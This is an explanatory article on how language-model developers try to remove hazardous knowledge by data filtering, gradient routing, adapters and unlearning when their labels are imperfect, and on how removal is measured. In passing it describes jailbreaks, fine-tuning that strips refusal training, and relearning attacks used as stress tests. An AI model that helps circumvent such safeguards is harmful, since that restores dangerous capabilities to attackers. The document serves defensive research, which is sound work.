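# Removing dangerous capabilities from language models when the labels are unreliable: data filtering, gradient routing and adapters

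## The task and the ways labels go wrong

A large language model learns to predict text by training on a very large body of writing, and can then answer questions on almost any subject the writing covered. Some of those subjects are dual-use, meaning the same knowledge can help or harm. For example, knowing how to manufacture vaccines overlaps with knowing how to develop biological weapons (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, 2026). Some developers therefore want a model that lacks one hazardous body of knowledge and stays good at everything else. To build it, they first have to label which training text carries the hazardous knowledge. Those labels are incomplete and often wrong, and removal methods differ a good deal in how well they tolerate such flaws.

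### How a model acquires hazardous knowledge, and why refusals leave it there

Training begins with pre-training, the longest and most expensive stage. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the model estimates the probability of every possible next token. The loss measures the error in this estimate. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so it is close to zero when that probability is high and grows as the probability falls. The model computes its estimates using its parameters, which are adjustable numbers. Current systems have billions of them. For each batch of text, the software calculates the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change if each parameter moved a little. It then moves each parameter a small step against its gradient (new value = old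 value − step size × gradient) and repeats the process with the next batch.

This loop works the same way whatever the text is about. Knowing some virology helps a model predict a paragraph about growing viruses in cell culture, so the updates add virology to its parameters, just as they add cookery when the text is a recipe. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) describe pre-training as giving models capabilities "essentially indiscriminately", and later stages of training as mostly making those capabilities usable.

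Those later stages consist largely of fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a much smaller and more selective set of examples. In refusal training, for example, the developer fine-tunes the model on hazardous requests paired with polite refusals until it refuses similar requests. The loss falls once the model's output changes, which can happen without any change to the parameters that hold the virology. Jain and colleagues (2023) call the result a "wrapper" around capabilities that are still there. Users can get past it with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to avoid triggering the refusal. Anyone with a copy of the parameters can also fine-tune the refusals away. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer have consistently undone even techniques designed to withstand it. Researchers are therefore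 interested in models that never learn the hazardous knowledge, or that store it where a developer can remove it.

### Labels, classifiers and their cost

The forget set is the data or subject that the model should lack knowledge of, and the retain set is the data or subjects on which it should still perform well. "Core" data is the general-purpose part of the retain set. The word "forget" is loose, since a model trained on filtered text has nothing to forget. In most experiments the forget set is a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on children's stories in two languages, and biology from a model trained on English Wikipedia. Rathi and Radford tried to remove medicine while keeping biology. They say they used a stand-in because they could not afford models large enough to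 show measurable dangerous ability.

The usual tool for labelling is a classifier, a program that gives each document (or each token) a score for how likely it is to belong to the forget set. The developer picks a decision threshold, and every document that scores above it gets the hazardous label. Two numbers describe the outcome:

- Precision is the share of flagged documents that really are hazardous.
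- Recall is the share of all hazardous documents that the classifier flags.

Lowering the threshold flags more text, which never lowers recall but usually lowers precision. O'Brien and colleagues set the threshold of one of their classifiers at 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, because they preferred losing harmless documents to keeping hazardous ones. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI developer Anthropic, reports results at a threshold of 0.939. The two thresholds come from different classifiers, so they do not show which filter was stricter. Many papers also report F1, a score between 0 and 1 that combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high.

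Developers could get better labels from a large model that reads every document closely, but the size of the corpus means this takes a lot of compute. *Motif 3* (2026), a recent language model, was pre-trained on about 12.5 trillion tokens. By a standard rule of thumb, a model with P parameters needs about 2 × P × D arithmetic operations to read D tokens and about 6 × P × D to train on them, so labelling the corpus with a model as big as the one being trained adds a third to the training compute. O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Labelling all of that text with the 70-billion-parameter model that helped them build their filter would have taken about two and a half times as much compute as the training run. They instead used a keyword search and then ran a small classifier on the documents it flagged, which took at most 0.83% of the training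 run's compute.

The ratio is more favorable for a developer who trains a much larger model, but Chen and colleagues ran into the same limit. Their best classifier on test documents was a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with an F1 of 0.96. It was too expensive to run over the whole corpus, so they used a much smaller model that scored 0.94. Rathi and Radford likewise used a 9-billion-parameter model to label a sample of text, then trained a 224-million-parameter classifier on that sample to do most of the labeling.

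### Four faults in a label

A missed example, or false negative, is hazardous text that isn't labelled as hazardous. If the developer is filtering, it stays in the training data and the model learns from it. Which examples are missed can matter more than how many. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in the peer-reviewed version of *Deep Ignorance*, suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from only a small subset of the training documents. That would explain why removing a few per cent of a corpus can work. It would also mean that missing a handful of documents from that subset could do disproportionate harm.

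A false alarm, or false positive, is harmless text labeled as hazardous. False positives make the model less useful, mostly in subjects closely related to the hazardous one. Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter for weapons-related text did most of its damage to ordinary chemistry and biology.

Labelling can be partial, leaving some text with no label. Unlike with mislabelling, the developer knows which text is in doubt and can hold it back, send it to a better labeller, or train on it under special rules. Shilov and colleagues provide a separate pool for documents with ambiguous classifier scores.

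The last fault is coarseness, where a label is right about the document as a whole but wrong about some of its parts. If a long, otherwise harmless article contains one hazardous paragraph, a developer with one label per document must either discard the whole article or keep the paragraph. Rathi and Radford recall that users could get basic French out of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model whose training documents were in English but sometimes quoted a line or two of French. In Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, each article was assigned a single topic, so any biology in articles on medicine or chemistry was left out of the forget set. Labelling individual tokens avoids this problem but is harder, because whether "virus" belongs to virology or to computer security depends on the words around it. Rathi and Radford's final token classifier reached an F1 of 0.894 on their test documents,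 against 0.941 for its document-level counterpart.

### A worked example

The keyword blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* flags any document containing at least two of 6,178 biological terms, and it reached only 44% precision at 98% recall. For the two main filtered models, it was the only filter applied to the main pre-training corpus, and it removed 8.42% of the documents. Shilov and colleagues cite the precision and recall, and the removal of over 8% of the training data, to show the weakness of filters that use little compute. However, they attribute these results to a hazardous-biology classifier, which in *Deep Ignorance* was a separate second stage.

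At a removal rate rounded to 8%, the filter would remove 80,000 documents from an illustrative corpus of one million. At 44% precision, about 35,200 of those would be hazardous and about 44,800 harmless. If those 35,200 were 98% of all the hazardous documents, the corpus would have started with about 35,900, and about 700 would remain in the training data. The real corpus held about 410 million documents, so at the same rates nearly 300,000 hazardous ones would have remained.

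Both percentages come from a test set that was unlike the web. About 36% of its documents were hazardous by the researchers' definition. Precision falls when hazardous documents are rarer, because the same blocklist raises more false alarms for each one it catches. O'Brien and colleagues also had the 70-billion-parameter model judge about 75,000 web documents that the blocklist had flagged, and it judged about 8,500 of them (11%) hazardous. This is only a rough check on the blocklist's precision, because they do not say that the documents were a random sample and the model can make mistakes. If 11% is closer to the true precision, the 80,000 removed documents include about 9,100 hazardous ones and nearly 71,000 harmless ones.

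The recall figure is even less reliable, because the blocklist had already flagged every web document in the test set, so none could count as a miss. The 98% therefore describes recall on scientific papers and machine-written variations on them. Recall on ordinary web pages is unknown. With 9,100 hazardous documents caught, 98% recall would mean fewer than 200 were missed, while 80% would mean about 2,300 were.

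### Random and systematic errors

A labelling error is random when it doesn't depend on a document's content, so every hazardous document is equally likely to be missed. Researchers can introduce such errors deliberately. Rathi and Radford flipped labels with a fixed probability, and Shilov and colleagues moved a chosen percentage of the Spanish stories into the unlabelled pool. An error is systematic when it does depend on the content, so the labeller repeatedly gets the same kind of document wrong.

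Real classifiers make systematic errors. O'Brien and colleagues started from expert-labelled examples that were almost all scientific papers, and they warn that a classifier trained on papers may not recognise the same knowledge in a lecture transcript, a news article or an exam question. They tried to fix this with the machine-written variations. Chen and colleagues tested their classifiers on synthetic documents, which a language model had written as answers to harmful and harmless questions. The prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, but when they added it as a second check on real pre-training documents, the resulting filter slightly raised the trained model's score on hazardous questions instead of reducing it. They suspect that the real documents differed too much from the synthetic ones.

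The distinction matters because random and systematic errors miss different material. If a classifier misses seven hundred hazardous documents at random, they are a thin sample of the whole subject, and the developer has many correctly labelled documents similar to nearly every one of them. Seven hundred missed for a common reason might be every laboratory protocol in the corpus that someone wrote up as a forum post. The model is then trained on all of that part of the subject, and running the same classifier again will not find the missed documents. Most of the experiments flip labels at random, so they provide little evidence about this second case.

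### Four approaches and where their supporters disagree

Data filtering removes text labelled as hazardous from the training data, either as whole documents or as single tokens. Gradient routing trains on all the text but uses each example's label to choose which parameters that example can update. The developer can then delete the parameters that hold knowledge of the hazardous subject. A third approach starts with a model trained on filtered data and adds an adapter for each hazardous subject. An adapter is a small, removable set of extra weights that the developer can switch on for trusted users. Unlearning starts with a model already trained on all the text and changes its parameters until the model no longer shows the unwanted knowledge.

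Roland and colleagues treat filtering as the gold standard for removal when labels are accurate, and few of the others would disagree. They differ on what to do when labels are missing. Shilov and colleagues argue that gradient routing copes better, because unlabelled hazardous text tends to update the parameters already set aside for its subject, an effect known as absorption. Rathi and Radford prefer to lower the classifier's threshold and use a larger model to compensate for the harmless text lost. Shilov and colleagues tested their claim on labels withheld at random and on Wikipedia's imperfect topic labels, while Rathi and Radford tested theirs by lowering the threshold of their own best classifier, with no errors added. It is less clear how well either remedy works when a classifier misses a whole kind of document.

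Supporters also disagree about how much later fine-tuning it takes to restore the removed knowledge and about what happens as models grow. Unlearning has done badly on the fine-tuning test. Shilov and colleagues expect larger models to need increasingly accurate filters. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective with size, up to 1.8 billion parameters, but they acknowledge that a far more capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples the filter misses. A developer who filters must also pay for a separate training run for every combination of knowledge it wants to offer. Gradient routing and adapters can supply several versions from one shared model, but they take more engineering and have not yet been tested at the size of the leading commercial systems.

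## How removal is measured

Researchers usually measure removal by the finished model's cross-entropy loss on text it has never seen, averaged over all the tokens in a test set. They aim for a high loss on forget-set text and a low one on retain-set text.

The test texts must be chosen carefully. Rathi and Radford used PubMed articles for medicine and bioRxiv preprints for biology. Shilov and colleagues reported separate losses for biology, for neighbouring subjects (medicine, chemistry and the environment) and for general knowledge. Roland and colleagues used academic papers for three of their four forget subjects (virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics). A model that had never seen an academic paper would predict them badly simply because of the citations and section headings. They therefore added general arXiv papers, processed in the same way, to the core data, so that a high loss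 on virology papers reflects missing knowledge of virology.

### Why raw loss misleads

Loss falls more and more slowly as a model trains. Over a wide range it roughly follows a power law:

loss = a × C^(−b)

Here C is the training compute, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to measured losses. Under this law, lowering the loss from L₁ to L₂ takes (L₁/L₂)^(1/b) times as much compute. If b is 0.1, going from 10 to 9 takes about 2.9 times as much compute, while going from 3 to 2 takes about 58 times as much. A model that guesses evenly among 50,257 tokens has a loss of about 10.8, so going from 10 to 9 requires little more than learning which words are common. A loss gap of 1.0 between two models can therefore mean that one has learned slightly less than the other or much less, depending on how low the losses are.

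Ablation, the deletion of the parameters set aside for the hazardous subject, can also distort the measured loss by leaving a model that gives extremely low probabilities to a few tokens. A token with a probability of one in a hundred adds 4.6 to the total loss, and one with a probability of one in a billion adds 20.7. If 5% of the tokens in a test set went from the first to the second, the average loss would rise by about 0.8, even though the model predicted the other 95% as well as before. The model would seem to have forgotten a lot, but a small correction to its output might restore most of the knowledge.

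### Calibration and token-by-token checks

Shilov and colleagues' form of gradient routing, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), ends with an ablation, so they guard against this with logit calibration. A logit is the raw score that a model gives each possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. The calibration adds one adjustable number to each token's logit, 50,257 numbers in all, and trains only those numbers to minimise:

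forget loss + 100 × retain loss

Because the added numbers are the same in every context, they can correct a model that assigns almost no probability to Spanish words, but they cannot help it predict which Spanish word comes next. The weight of 100 keeps the calibration from improving predictions in Spanish by making those in English worse. Shilov and colleagues also calibrate the filtered models, using forget-set text that those models never saw in training, so every method gets the same help.

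A plot of individual token losses in the biology test set shows that SGTM moderately raised the loss on many tokens. If a few tokens had caused the high average loss, the plot would have had a long tail of extreme values.

Roland and colleagues' method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), gives the network one small removable module per hazardous subject. They coloured each token in three sentences, one each from virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, by how much its loss exceeded the baseline's. With the module removed, loss rose mostly on specialist terms such as "viral" and "fission" and barely changed on grammatical words. However, they chose the sentences to illustrate the effect, and an unlearning method called MaxEnt produced a similar pattern. MaxEnt trains a finished model to spread its probability evenly over the possible next tokens in forget-set text, and fine-tuning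 restored most of what it had removed. The pattern is evidence that a method affected the intended subject, but not that the removal will last.

### Converting loss into compute

All three studies also convert loss into compute by calculating how much training compute an ordinary, unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on the same text. They differ in where they get the curve that relates the unfiltered model's loss to its compute.

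For GRAM the curve comes from the baseline's own training. Roland and colleagues measured its loss on each subject about 100 times during training and fitted:

L(s) = A × (s + s₀)^(−α)

In this formula s is the number of training steps, and A, s₀ and α are constants for that subject. Turning the formula round gives the step at which the baseline reached any loss ℓ:

s(ℓ) = (A/ℓ)^(1/α) − s₀

The compute ratio is s(ℓ) for the tested model divided by s(ℓ) for the finished baseline. Steps can be used in place of compute because the baseline's size is fixed. The baseline scores 1, and a model that beats it scores above 1. A lower ratio on the forget set means more forgetting.

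The forget-set ratio stays above its ideal of 0 even for a model that never trained on the topic, because general text teaches grammar and common words, which help with any subject. In an experiment on children's stories, 26-million-parameter models trained without certain topics averaged 0.78 on them, so a ratio of 0.78 does not mean that 78% of the knowledge survived. In one test prompt, a boy wakes to a strange whirring noise outside his home. The baseline continued with a spaceship landing in the backyard, while a model trained without the "alien encounters" topic had a little robot jump out of a broom. A GRAM ratio is therefore best compared with the ratio of an accurately filtered model on the same text.

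Shilov and colleagues built their curve from four unfiltered models of 34 to 254 million parameters, each trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, which is close to the best use of a given amount of compute. They fitted the power law to the final losses, separately for each group of test articles, and defined:

compute penalty = 1 − (compute the baseline needs to reach loss ℓ ÷ the baseline's full compute)

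On biology, the penalty was 95% for a filter that removed only biology articles, 96% for one that also removed neighbouring subjects, and 99% for SGTM. A 95% penalty leaves five times as much compute as a 99% penalty (5% versus 1%). The 99% figure is the least certain, because the remaining 1% is less compute than any of the four measured models used. With tokens in proportion to parameters, compute grows with the square of model size, so the smallest model used just under 2% of the compute of the largest. Penalties can also be negative. The biology-only filter had a penalty of −10% on general knowledge, because the filtered model trained for as many steps as the baseline and spent more of them on general text.

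Rathi and Radford also compared models of different sizes, but they joined the baseline's points with straight lines on logarithmic axes instead of fitting one power law. Their headline figure is:

compute slowdown = compute spent on the filtered model ÷ compute the baseline needs to match its loss

For their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, removing medical tokens gave a slowdown of over 7,000 on medical text, compared with about 30 for removing whole documents. The larger figure probably involves some extrapolation too. Their smallest reported model has 61 million parameters and would need roughly 1/900 of the compute of the largest, so to find the point at 1/7,000 they would have had to extend the baseline's line beyond its smallest model.

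In theory, the three measures are easy to convert into one another. Suppose b is 0.1 and a removal method leaves the loss on forget-set text 5% above the baseline's. The baseline would have reached that loss with about 61% of its compute, since 1.05^(−1/0.1) = 1.05^(−10) ≈ 0.61.

| Measure | Where the baseline curve comes from | Result for a loss 5% above baseline, b = 0.1 | More forgetting means |
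|---|---|---|---|
| Compute ratio (GRAM) | One training run at one model size | 0.61, if s₀ is negligible | A lower number |
| Compute penalty (SGTM) | Four models of 34 to 254 million parameters | 39% | A higher number |
| Compute slowdown (token filtering) | Models of up to 1.8 billion parameters | 1.6-fold | A higher number |

The ratio depends heavily on b. If b were 0.05, the same 5% increase in loss would give a ratio of 0.38. Even small errors in the loss also affect the compute estimate. When b is 0.1, a 1% error in the loss shifts the estimate by about 10%.

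### Why the three figures cannot be ranked

The experiments don't show that token filtering is far superior to SGTM and GRAM, or that GRAM is almost useless, though the results can give that impression when converted to the same scale. GRAM's ratio on its forget subjects was 0.60 in one experiment, which nominally equals a penalty of 40% or a slowdown of 1.7. SGTM's penalty of 99% nominally equals a slowdown of 100, and token filtering's slowdown was 7,000.

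Part of the gap comes from differences in how the studies draw their curves. A small model at the end of a well-chosen training run usually reaches a given high loss with less compute than a large model early in a long run. The same loss therefore gives a lower ratio on a curve drawn across model sizes, as in the SGTM and token-filtering studies, than on GRAM's curve from a single run.

The baselines had also learned different amounts about the forget set. Biology made up 3.7% of the tokens in Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia corpus, while each of GRAM's four subjects made up 0.25% of its training data. A baseline trained on little virology improves on virology papers mostly by learning English and academic prose. A model trained without virology learns these too, so its ratio stays high.

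The studies also average their losses over different tokens. Rathi and Radford removed unrelated tokens from their medical test articles, so most of the words they average over concern medicine. The other two studies average over every token, including thousands of easy ones that no removal method would affect, so the same amount of forgetting raises their loss less. Only the SGTM study calibrated its losses.

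Finally, the studies used labels of different quality. GRAM's 0.60 comes from a 400-million-parameter model trained with half the labels missing. The 99% comes from a 254-million-parameter model trained with Wikipedia's automatic topic labels, and the 7,000 comes from models whose training text Rathi and Radford filtered with their best classifier. Comparisons within a study are much safer because the methods share a baseline and a test set.

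### Leakage

Compute measures show how badly a model predicts forget-set text, but not how much it picked up from the examples that the labeller missed. Shilov and colleagues designed a separate measure for this and called it leakage. They first trained ordinary models on all the retain data plus increasing amounts of Spanish, and recorded the Spanish loss for each amount. They then took an SGTM model, looked up its Spanish loss after ablation, and read off how much Spanish an ordinary model would have needed to do equally well:

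leakage = equivalent number of forget tokens in ordinary training ÷ number of unlabelled forget tokens the SGTM model saw

In one run, the SGTM model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but had the same loss on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000. Dividing the second number by the first gives a leakage of about 0.007. Data filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because the model trains on every example the filter misses just as an ordinary model would.

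Two features of the set-up could bias the measured leakage in opposite directions. First, the researchers used uncalibrated losses to keep the comparison across model sizes simple. If ablation inflated the loss on some tokens, the model would appear less capable in Spanish than it is, and the measured leakage would be too low. Second, labelled Spanish stories could update the embeddings, the parameters that represent each token, and ablation leaves these in place. Some of the remaining Spanish ability may therefore come from labelled stories, but the formula counts all of it as coming from unlabelled ones, which would make the measured leakage too high. The experiment does not separate the two effects.

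### The relearning test

A high loss could mean the knowledge is gone, or only that the model no longer shows it. In a relearning test, researchers fine-tune the model on forget-set text, as someone with a copy of the parameters could, and measure how fast the loss falls.

One version measures how much fine-tuning a model needs to reach the loss of the unfiltered baseline. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned all the parameters on an equal mixture of biology and other articles, with about 260,000 biology tokens in each step, and counted the steps. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned on PubMed text and chose, for each model, the learning rate (the step size) that reached the baseline loss soonest. Choosing the learning rate this way makes the test stricter, since a removal method cannot look robust merely because the attacker chose a poor one.

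A model that is worse at everything may also relearn slowly, so a method that damages general ability could seem to remove a capability more thoroughly than it does. To check for this, Shilov and colleagues repeated the test on filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when the models' general-knowledge loss matched SGTM's.

Roland and colleagues instead set a fixed limit on the attacker's data and training. For each forget subject, they take 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens and train the model on them for up to 200 passes. The sequences total about half a million tokens, roughly as much new text as Shilov and colleagues use in two steps. For the children's stories, they used 128 sequences and 75 steps. They keep the lowest loss the model reaches on separate test text and report it as a compute ratio. They describe this as a limited adversary and expect that one with much more data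 or compute would partly restore the knowledge, even in a filtered model.

The fixed budget also complicates comparisons between model sizes. GRAM's larger models train on more data, so the same half-million tokens equal about a fifth of the virology text used to train the 50-million-parameter model but only 0.2% of that used for the 5-billion-parameter model. If larger models recover less in this test, part of the reason is that the attacker has less data relative to what the baseline learned from.

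### What stand-ins and loss cannot show

Spanish is easy to separate because each story is in one language and many Spanish tokens never occur in the English stories. Hazardous virology, by contrast, shares nearly all its vocabulary with ordinary virology. Wikipedia biology is more realistic in that respect, but Shilov and colleagues think it makes up a larger share of the training text than real hazardous material would, which gives the method more labelled examples. They saw similar trends when they repeated the experiment with articles on the military and warfare, so the result is probably not specific to biology.

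GRAM's virology, cybersecurity and nuclear papers are closer to the real concern, but they are ordinary published papers that Roland and colleagues labelled by the collection they came from. A high loss on the virology papers shows that a model is bad at predicting virology in general. The model might still know the few procedures that would help someone build a weapon, and knowing them would barely change a loss averaged over many thousands of tokens. This is a serious gap in the measurement if precise scientific knowledge comes from a small subset of documents, as O'Brien and colleagues suspect.

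WMDP, a benchmark that Li and colleagues published in 2024, tests models' knowledge of hazardous subjects directly with multiple-choice questions. Small models are too weak for it. If the unfiltered baseline does no better than guessing, researchers can't judge the filter by whether the filtered model also guesses. Shilov and colleagues give this as their reason for relying on loss, though they accept that loss may not reflect performance on real tasks. Roland and colleagues also use loss alone, which they call a strong predictor of such performance but one that may not give a complete picture.

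Of the three studies, only Rathi and Radford's tests models with questions. They had a particular reason to distrust loss, because one version of their method, loss masking, keeps medical tokens in the model's input but doesn't train the model to predict them. The model's loss on medical text would rise even if it had learned some medicine from those tokens.

The multiple-choice questions came from two medical exam collections, MedMCQA and MedQA-USMLE, and from the medical parts of MMLU, a general test. Other parts of MMLU covered biology and unrelated subjects. The free-response questions were common health questions from the public, and another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each answer was relevant, coherent and correct. Everyday instructions served as the control. Outside these three studies, Chen and colleagues also scored their filtered models on hazardous questions.

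Even with medicine as the stand-in, Rathi and Radford could run these tests only on their 1.8-billion-parameter models, because the smaller baselines gave no usable signal. The larger models also did poorly after training on ordinary web text, so the researchers switched to educational web pages. They then had to teach the models the question format with about 122,000 multiple-choice questions, which raised accuracy on held-out questions of the same kinds from 23% to 66%.

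Question tests also have limits. The filtered models scored close to chance on the two exam collections, and such scores don't show whether a model lacks the subject completely or knows a little. Rathi and Radford add that many benchmarks test knowledge of facts more than the ability to use them. A model may also not need to remember a fact if a user can paste the relevant document into the prompt. Shilov and colleagues and Rathi and Radford both report that O'Brien and colleagues found filtered models open to this attack, which neither a loss on held-out text nor a closed-book exam would detect.

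## The case for filtering the training data

Supporters of filtering point out that a model cannot output information it never learned, whereas safeguards added after training mostly leave the knowledge in place and rely on users failing to reach it. O'Brien and colleagues argue that even "a fully jailbroken model" is unlikely to help an attacker if it lacks dangerous knowledge. The argument is strongest for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. After release, the developer can no longer watch conversations or block requests, so any protection has to be in the parameters themselves.

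Filtering is also easy to adopt because it changes only the training data. The architecture, the loss and the rule for updating parameters stay the same, so the developer's training software and every later stage of fine-tuning still work. Filtering also makes experiments easier to interpret. If two models have the same size and settings and differ only in their training text, the filter is the likely cause of any large difference in their capabilities.

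Filtering works in practice only if it removes enough hazardous text to weaken the dangerous capability, and the model still performs adequately without the harmless text removed along with it.

### How the *Deep Ignorance* filter works

O'Brien and colleagues started with labelled papers from the makers of the WMDP benchmark: 24,453 on subjects related to biological weapons and 66,360 on general biology. They then built and ran the filter in four steps.

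1. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, read 15,231 of the hazard-related papers and listed scientific terms unlikely to appear in general text. It then judged each term again on its own. The researchers kept a term only if hazard-related papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences, which left the blocklist of 6,178.
2. A keyword search went through the whole corpus. Documents with fewer than two blocklisted terms, over 90% of the total, went straight into the training data.
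3. A small classifier called ModernBERT-Large read the flagged documents in pieces. If any piece scored above the threshold, the whole document was removed.
4. The researchers trained new models from scratch on the remaining text.

A stricter version of the filter skips the third step and discards everything the blocklist flags.

The 40% rule helps explain why the blocklist flags so much harmless text, since a term can be more common in ordinary biology papers than in hazardous ones and still make the list. A random sample of the terms includes "bioinformatics", "coronaviruses" and "immunosuppressive therapies". The classifier is meant to let harmless documents back in. It was trained on about 198,000 examples, roughly a third of them hazard-related. Many of those were papers that a smaller Llama model had rewritten in other styles. O'Brien and colleagues used one prompt to produce a conversational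 graduate lecture with rhetorical questions and another to produce a multiple-choice exam.

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained in two stages. The main stage used 500 billion tokens of web text. The final stage, annealing, used 50 billion tokens, half from the web and the rest from academic papers, Wikipedia and question-and-answer material. For both of the main filtered models, the researchers filtered the main-stage text with the blocklist alone. For annealing, the "strong filter" used only the blocklist and removed 9.36% of documents, while the "weak filter" added the classifier and removed 4.96%. The researchers replaced the documents that the weak filter removed with ones that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had passed, so that the model would still train on about as much scientific text.

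Filtering used at most 0.83% of the compute for one training run, mostly for preparation. Writing the synthetic examples took about half of the filtering compute, while running the classifier over the corpus took only about 0.25% of the training compute. Filtering's share looks larger when measured in machine time. The full filtering run occupied 80 graphics processors for about a day and a half, or 2,880 processor-hours, which is about 18% of the roughly 15,600 needed to train one model. However, a developer only has to filter the data once and can train any number of models on the result.

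### What the filtered models knew

The biology part of WMDP has 1,273 questions with four options each, so guessing scores 25%. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option, which takes no knowledge of biology, scores 46%, so they made two stricter versions of the test.

For the first version, they showed three other language models only the answer options and dropped the 405 questions that all three answered correctly, which left 868 multiple-choice questions. The other version, called cloze, has 1,076 questions and never shows the model the options together. Software places each option after the question in turn and measures the probability the model assigns to it, corrected for length. The option with the highest corrected probability counts as the model's answer.

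They measured general ability with four public tests. MMLU covers school and university subjects, and PIQA covers everyday physical reasoning. In HellaSwag the model chooses a plausible continuation of a text, and in LAMBADA it predicts the last word of a passage.

| Filter on web text | Filter on annealing text | Hazard questions, multiple choice | Hazard questions, cloze | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
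|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist (strong filter) | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist (weak filter) | Blocklist and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 56.2% |

All four filtered models scored close to chance on the cloze questions, but on the multiple-choice questions they kept between half and two-thirds of the baseline's margin over chance. Part of that margin may come from skilled guessing, because a model that sees all the options can still rule some out. The filtered models might have scored lower than the baseline simply because the filter had removed exam-style text. To check, the researchers fine-tuned the baseline and the weak-filter model on nearly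 99,000 multiple-choice documents that had passed the blocklist. Both gained about two points on the hazard questions, so the gap stayed almost the same.

Filtering did little damage to the general scores, but the scores don't show that it improves a model. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from LAMBADA, a test of finishing passages of fiction, where it scored 54.1% against the baseline's 47.1%. There is no obvious reason why removing virology should help with this, and the baseline scored 51.9% on the same test in another of the paper's evaluations. Without LAMBADA, the averages are 59.0% for the baseline, 59.2% for the weak filter and 58.3% for the strong filter. The strong filter's clearest loss was 1.7 points on MMLU. O'Brien and colleagues claim no apparent harm only for subjects outside biology.

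Removing about a twelfth of the web text did surprisingly little harm. O'Brien and colleagues think that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. They base this on models they trained only until the baseline could answer half of the full set of hazard questions. A stronger baseline would have had more hazardous knowledge and more general ability to lose.

The filter also matched the test unusually well, because its blocklist and classifier were both built using a collection that included the papers behind the WMDP questions. The results show what filtering can do when a developer already has thousands of good examples of the text it wants to remove, which may not always be the case.

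Circuit breaking, which trains a finished model so that hazardous text scrambles its internal activity, suppressed hazardous knowledge slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions and slightly worse on the cloze test. The methods differed more under fine-tuning, which the filtered models withstood far longer. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) reports that suppressing the subject during training on filtered text makes knowledge of it even harder to restore.

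### Anthropic's test of a classifier

Chen and colleagues filtered out text on a wider range of hazards, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They started with no labelled documents, so they compared several ways of finding hazardous text. They prompted a large model with a "constitution", a written description of what counts as harmful, and fine-tuned a small model on harmful and harmless examples. They also trained a "canary" model on hazardous text. If the canary predicted a document much better than an ordinary model did, the document was probably hazardous. The methods that needed the least compute searched for pairs of words that suggest hazardous text, or for names on a list.

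The researchers chose the small fine-tuned model. Adding the list of names did not consistently improve the results, possibly because the classifier already caught most of the text that the names would have flagged. They also read samples of the flagged documents and found the kind of information they wanted to remove. This checked for false alarms but could not reveal what the classifier had missed.

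They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered text and the other on filtered text. To keep the number of examples equal, they drew the filtered set from a larger pool. At their chosen threshold, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with a margin of ±0.4 points on each figure. They express the result relative to chance:

(30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.67

The filtered model therefore kept about two-thirds of the baseline's margin over guessing, which is the 33% reduction Anthropic reports. The same formula gives 0.50 for the weak filter in *Deep Ignorance* on multiple-choice questions and 0.16 on cloze. The results are not strictly comparable, because the models and questions were different. Anthropic's baseline also scored less than nine points above guessing, which makes it hard to tell a thorough filter from a mediocre one.

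Scores did not drop significantly at that threshold on any of the tests of harmless capabilities. These tests covered prose, computer code, mathematics, general knowledge, and school and university questions in chemistry and biology. The mathematics scores were noisy, rising at some thresholds and falling at others.

Chen and colleagues describe the model only as medium-sized and do not say how much text they removed. They replaced the removed documents with fresh text from a larger pool, so their results don't show whether filtering would harm a model whose developer has already used all the good text it can find. That developer would have to repeat some text or train on less. O'Brien and colleagues repeated a small part of their corpus, with little apparent harm.

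### Filtering single tokens

Document labels are coarse for a subject like medicine. In the educational web text that Rathi and Radford used, about 77% of documents had at least one medical token. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but their token labels marked only about half the tokens in those documents as medical.

To remove only the medical tokens, Rathi and Radford needed examples with a label on every token. People rarely label text that way, so the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. Many of the features respond to a recognisable subject. They took an existing autoencoder with about 16,000 features, trained on Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. One language model described each feature, and another judged whether the description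 was medical. After discarding features with unreliable descriptions, they had 600 medical ones.

A token got the medical label if at least two of these features were active on it at four or more standard deviations above their average. Requiring two features guarded against wrong labels caused by a single badly described one. Any token next to a medical one then got the label too if it had some activity on at least one medical feature, and the process repeated until no more tokens qualified. This second rule is meant to catch whole phrases such as "insert the catheter", where the researchers want to remove all three words and not only "catheter".

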